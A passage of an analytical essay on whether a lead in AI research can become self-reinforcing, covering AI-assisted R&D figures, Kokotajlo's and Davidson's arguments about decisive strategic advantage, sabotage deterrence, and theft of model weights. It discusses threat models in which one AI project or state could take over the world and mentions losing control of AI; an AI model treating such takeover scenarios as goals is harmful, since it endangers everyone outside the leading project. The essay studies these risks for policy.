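People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. According to a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating, or for AI that improves itself without people. A company can therefore truthfully claim recursive self-improvement because AI helped its staff build better AI, and readers may think the AI is improving itself without people.

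The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing most of its code. Press reports put the share at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Either figure would be a poor measure of research speed. Both articles report that checking the code had become the bottleneck because people still had to do it, which Anthropic gave as an example of Amdahl's law.

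A later measure covers more of the work. In September Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Suppose that share of the work would have taken 26 percent of the researchers' time, and that Claude does it instantly. The whole process would then be at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. At 90 percent it could be up to ten times as fast, so the rapid rise since February matters more than the August level. But Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable.

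Others see less acceleration. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam interprets the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists tried to work out what such figures imply. They break the feedback into steps that researchers can estimate separately. According to the METR note, which two of them wrote, the most uncertain step is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration might stop because researchers run short of data, chips or experiments. It might also do little for abilities outside AI research, so that a laboratory could pull ahead in research without getting much better at finding tanks. The two economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out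 a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and want AI companies to publish more data.

Even a precise estimate of this feedback would not give the value of k, because k includes only the part of the speed-up that followers do not share. Anthropic sells Claude, so other companies can use it to speed up their own research. The best open models are still only months behind the closed ones, which suggests that k has not yet been far above s. The short lag does not prove that k is below s, because if everyone is moving faster, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability.

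Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely. AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose the direction, so that a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could completely take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic believes it is on the second path, where a laboratory might move very fast, but its rivals could hire people and buy tools to do the same.

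### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that an AI lead could become decisive even if AI does not improve in a sudden leap. He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects making progress together. He still gave a chance of more than 30 percent that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

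He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster than it did then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did.

Kokotajlo then argued that one project could get that far ahead by hoarding its discoveries. Every project can use public discoveries, but only the leader can use its own secret ones, so it can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. If research sped up 10 to 100 times, leaks would not speed up as much, because the people and institutions keeping the secrets would be much the same as now. Investors or a government could also support the project for years while it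 sold little. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project.

The historical claim is doubtful. Winning battles against older weapons is much easier than governing the world, which the United States could not have done even with an atomic monopoly. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself explained a different mistake.

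A lead can grow in discoveries while it shrinks in time. Suppose the leader is 100 discoveries ahead and each project makes 100 a year, so the follower is a year behind. If both then work ten times faster, the follower can make those 100 discoveries in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need to be 1,000 discoveries ahead. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents discoveries everyone can use, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

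The feedback model has the same problem. With k = 2 and s = 1.5, the gap in ability doubles about every 17 months, but if the general pace of research doubles every year, the gap in time halves about every three and a half years. A leader who starts three ordinary years ahead and needs the equivalent of thirty would have to widen the ability gap tenfold, which would take about 4.6 years with k = 2 and would never happen with k = 0.5.

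Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely now than in the past. He guessed that a company could probably gain such an advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of several years of fast progress. A reader commenting on his review distinguished a broad advantage from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important ability. A tall advantage is the closest match to a narrow military lead. The reader expected each new ability to improve quickly at first and then level off, which would give followers time to catch up.

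### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson makes an economic version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Davidson's example of such growth is

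Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − cY0t)

where Y0 is the starting output and c is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is cY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 percent of the world's output, and the larger one grows at 10 percent a year at first. Its share rises to about 67 percent after five years, 78 percent after eight and 92 percent after nine and a half. The formula gives infinite output at ten years, so it must break down before then, but until it does, the larger country extends its lead without attacking anyone.

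Davidson then considers the objection that smaller countries could trade with each other and form a bloc. The United States has about 25 percent of world output and would lose to a bloc with the other 75 percent. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change could take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive, but the leader could soon recover the cost if output later doubles every year.

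Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. They can take apart a robot or train a model on another model's answers. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI would be worth most if it could direct workers and machines in other countries' factories, such as Germany's, which would then be building the new technology themselves. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

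Davidson also describes how a country could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest during its lead would stay ahead even after others had copied its technology. This is speculative, but the principle has a precedent in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used what may have been a temporary lead in drones to take territory it still holds.

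### The case against lasting dominance

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects very advanced AI to come from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He expects no single moment that would let one country dominate the rest. Problems in biology or strategy are often too complicated for more intelligence to bring a proportional gain. Even where it does, scientists must test discoveries and factories must make products, which could take years.

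Kokotajlo and Davidson also assume that progress is gradual, which weakens the argument from gradual progress against a self-reinforcing lead. A gap that doubles every 17 months grows without sudden jumps, but it is more than thirty times as large after about seven years. A better objection is that countries may lead in different areas. A country that leads in software may depend on another for robots or batteries, and then neither can use its lead against the other without hurting itself.

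The fourth kind of feedback, hindering rivals, also works against the leader. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would deter each other from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure when the other had gone too far.

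States might try sabotage anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet in a single round both sides choose sabotage. The possibility of wonder weapons or a first strike makes the game less stable, while shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create a reason to cooperate. Real governments have more options than this game allows, but it does show why a leader cannot assume that only its rival will be hindered. In the feedback model, sabotage lowers the leader's k, and a follower can attempt it even when far behind.

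In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus more on what states should do while it is unknown whether an AI lead can reinforce itself. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner's advantage will be overwhelming and lasting, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They want Washington to make the US AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to an enemy's new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

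The plan makes most sense if leads are temporary, because a country that gets through the dangerous period can then recover. If a lead can reinforce itself, getting through the early years may not be enough, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that a late response would achieve much less than an early one. Keeping several options open is still sensible when nobody knows whether a lead will fade, but Frelinger and Mueller's advice is not evidence that it will.

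### Whether the leader can keep its discoveries

Kokotajlo, Davidson and Mazarr all accept that AI could bring large advantages, and none of their arguments depends on a sudden leap. They disagree mainly about whether one country can keep enough of its discoveries to itself, for long enough, while research speeds up everywhere. In the model, the question is whether k stays above s.

There is a good argument that leaks could become rarer. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that once AI systems do the research, human researchers may not know the important secrets, so a rival would have nobody to bribe or recruit. The reader also expects the leader's AI to be better at keeping hackers out. If so, knowledge of how to build AI might stop spreading just when it became most valuable.

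But the same change would make a successful theft much worse. A spy in an ordinary laboratory learns part of what some researchers know, whereas a thief who copied the weights of an AI researcher would have the whole research staff and could run as many copies as the thief had chips for. Leaks might then become rare but very large, and an average value of s would be a poor measure of how safe the lead was.

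A company has to let customers use its models to earn revenue and collect data, but customers can copy from the models they use. A government that kept its best model secret would reduce leaks but give up much of the income and data that help a lead grow. It might accept that loss for a model that does AI research, because the model would still improve its successors.

A state that led in AI for research could also renew its narrow military leads, because faster research would help it finish each new drone program before the enemy had countered the last one. Faster research would help less when the next update needed new hardware.
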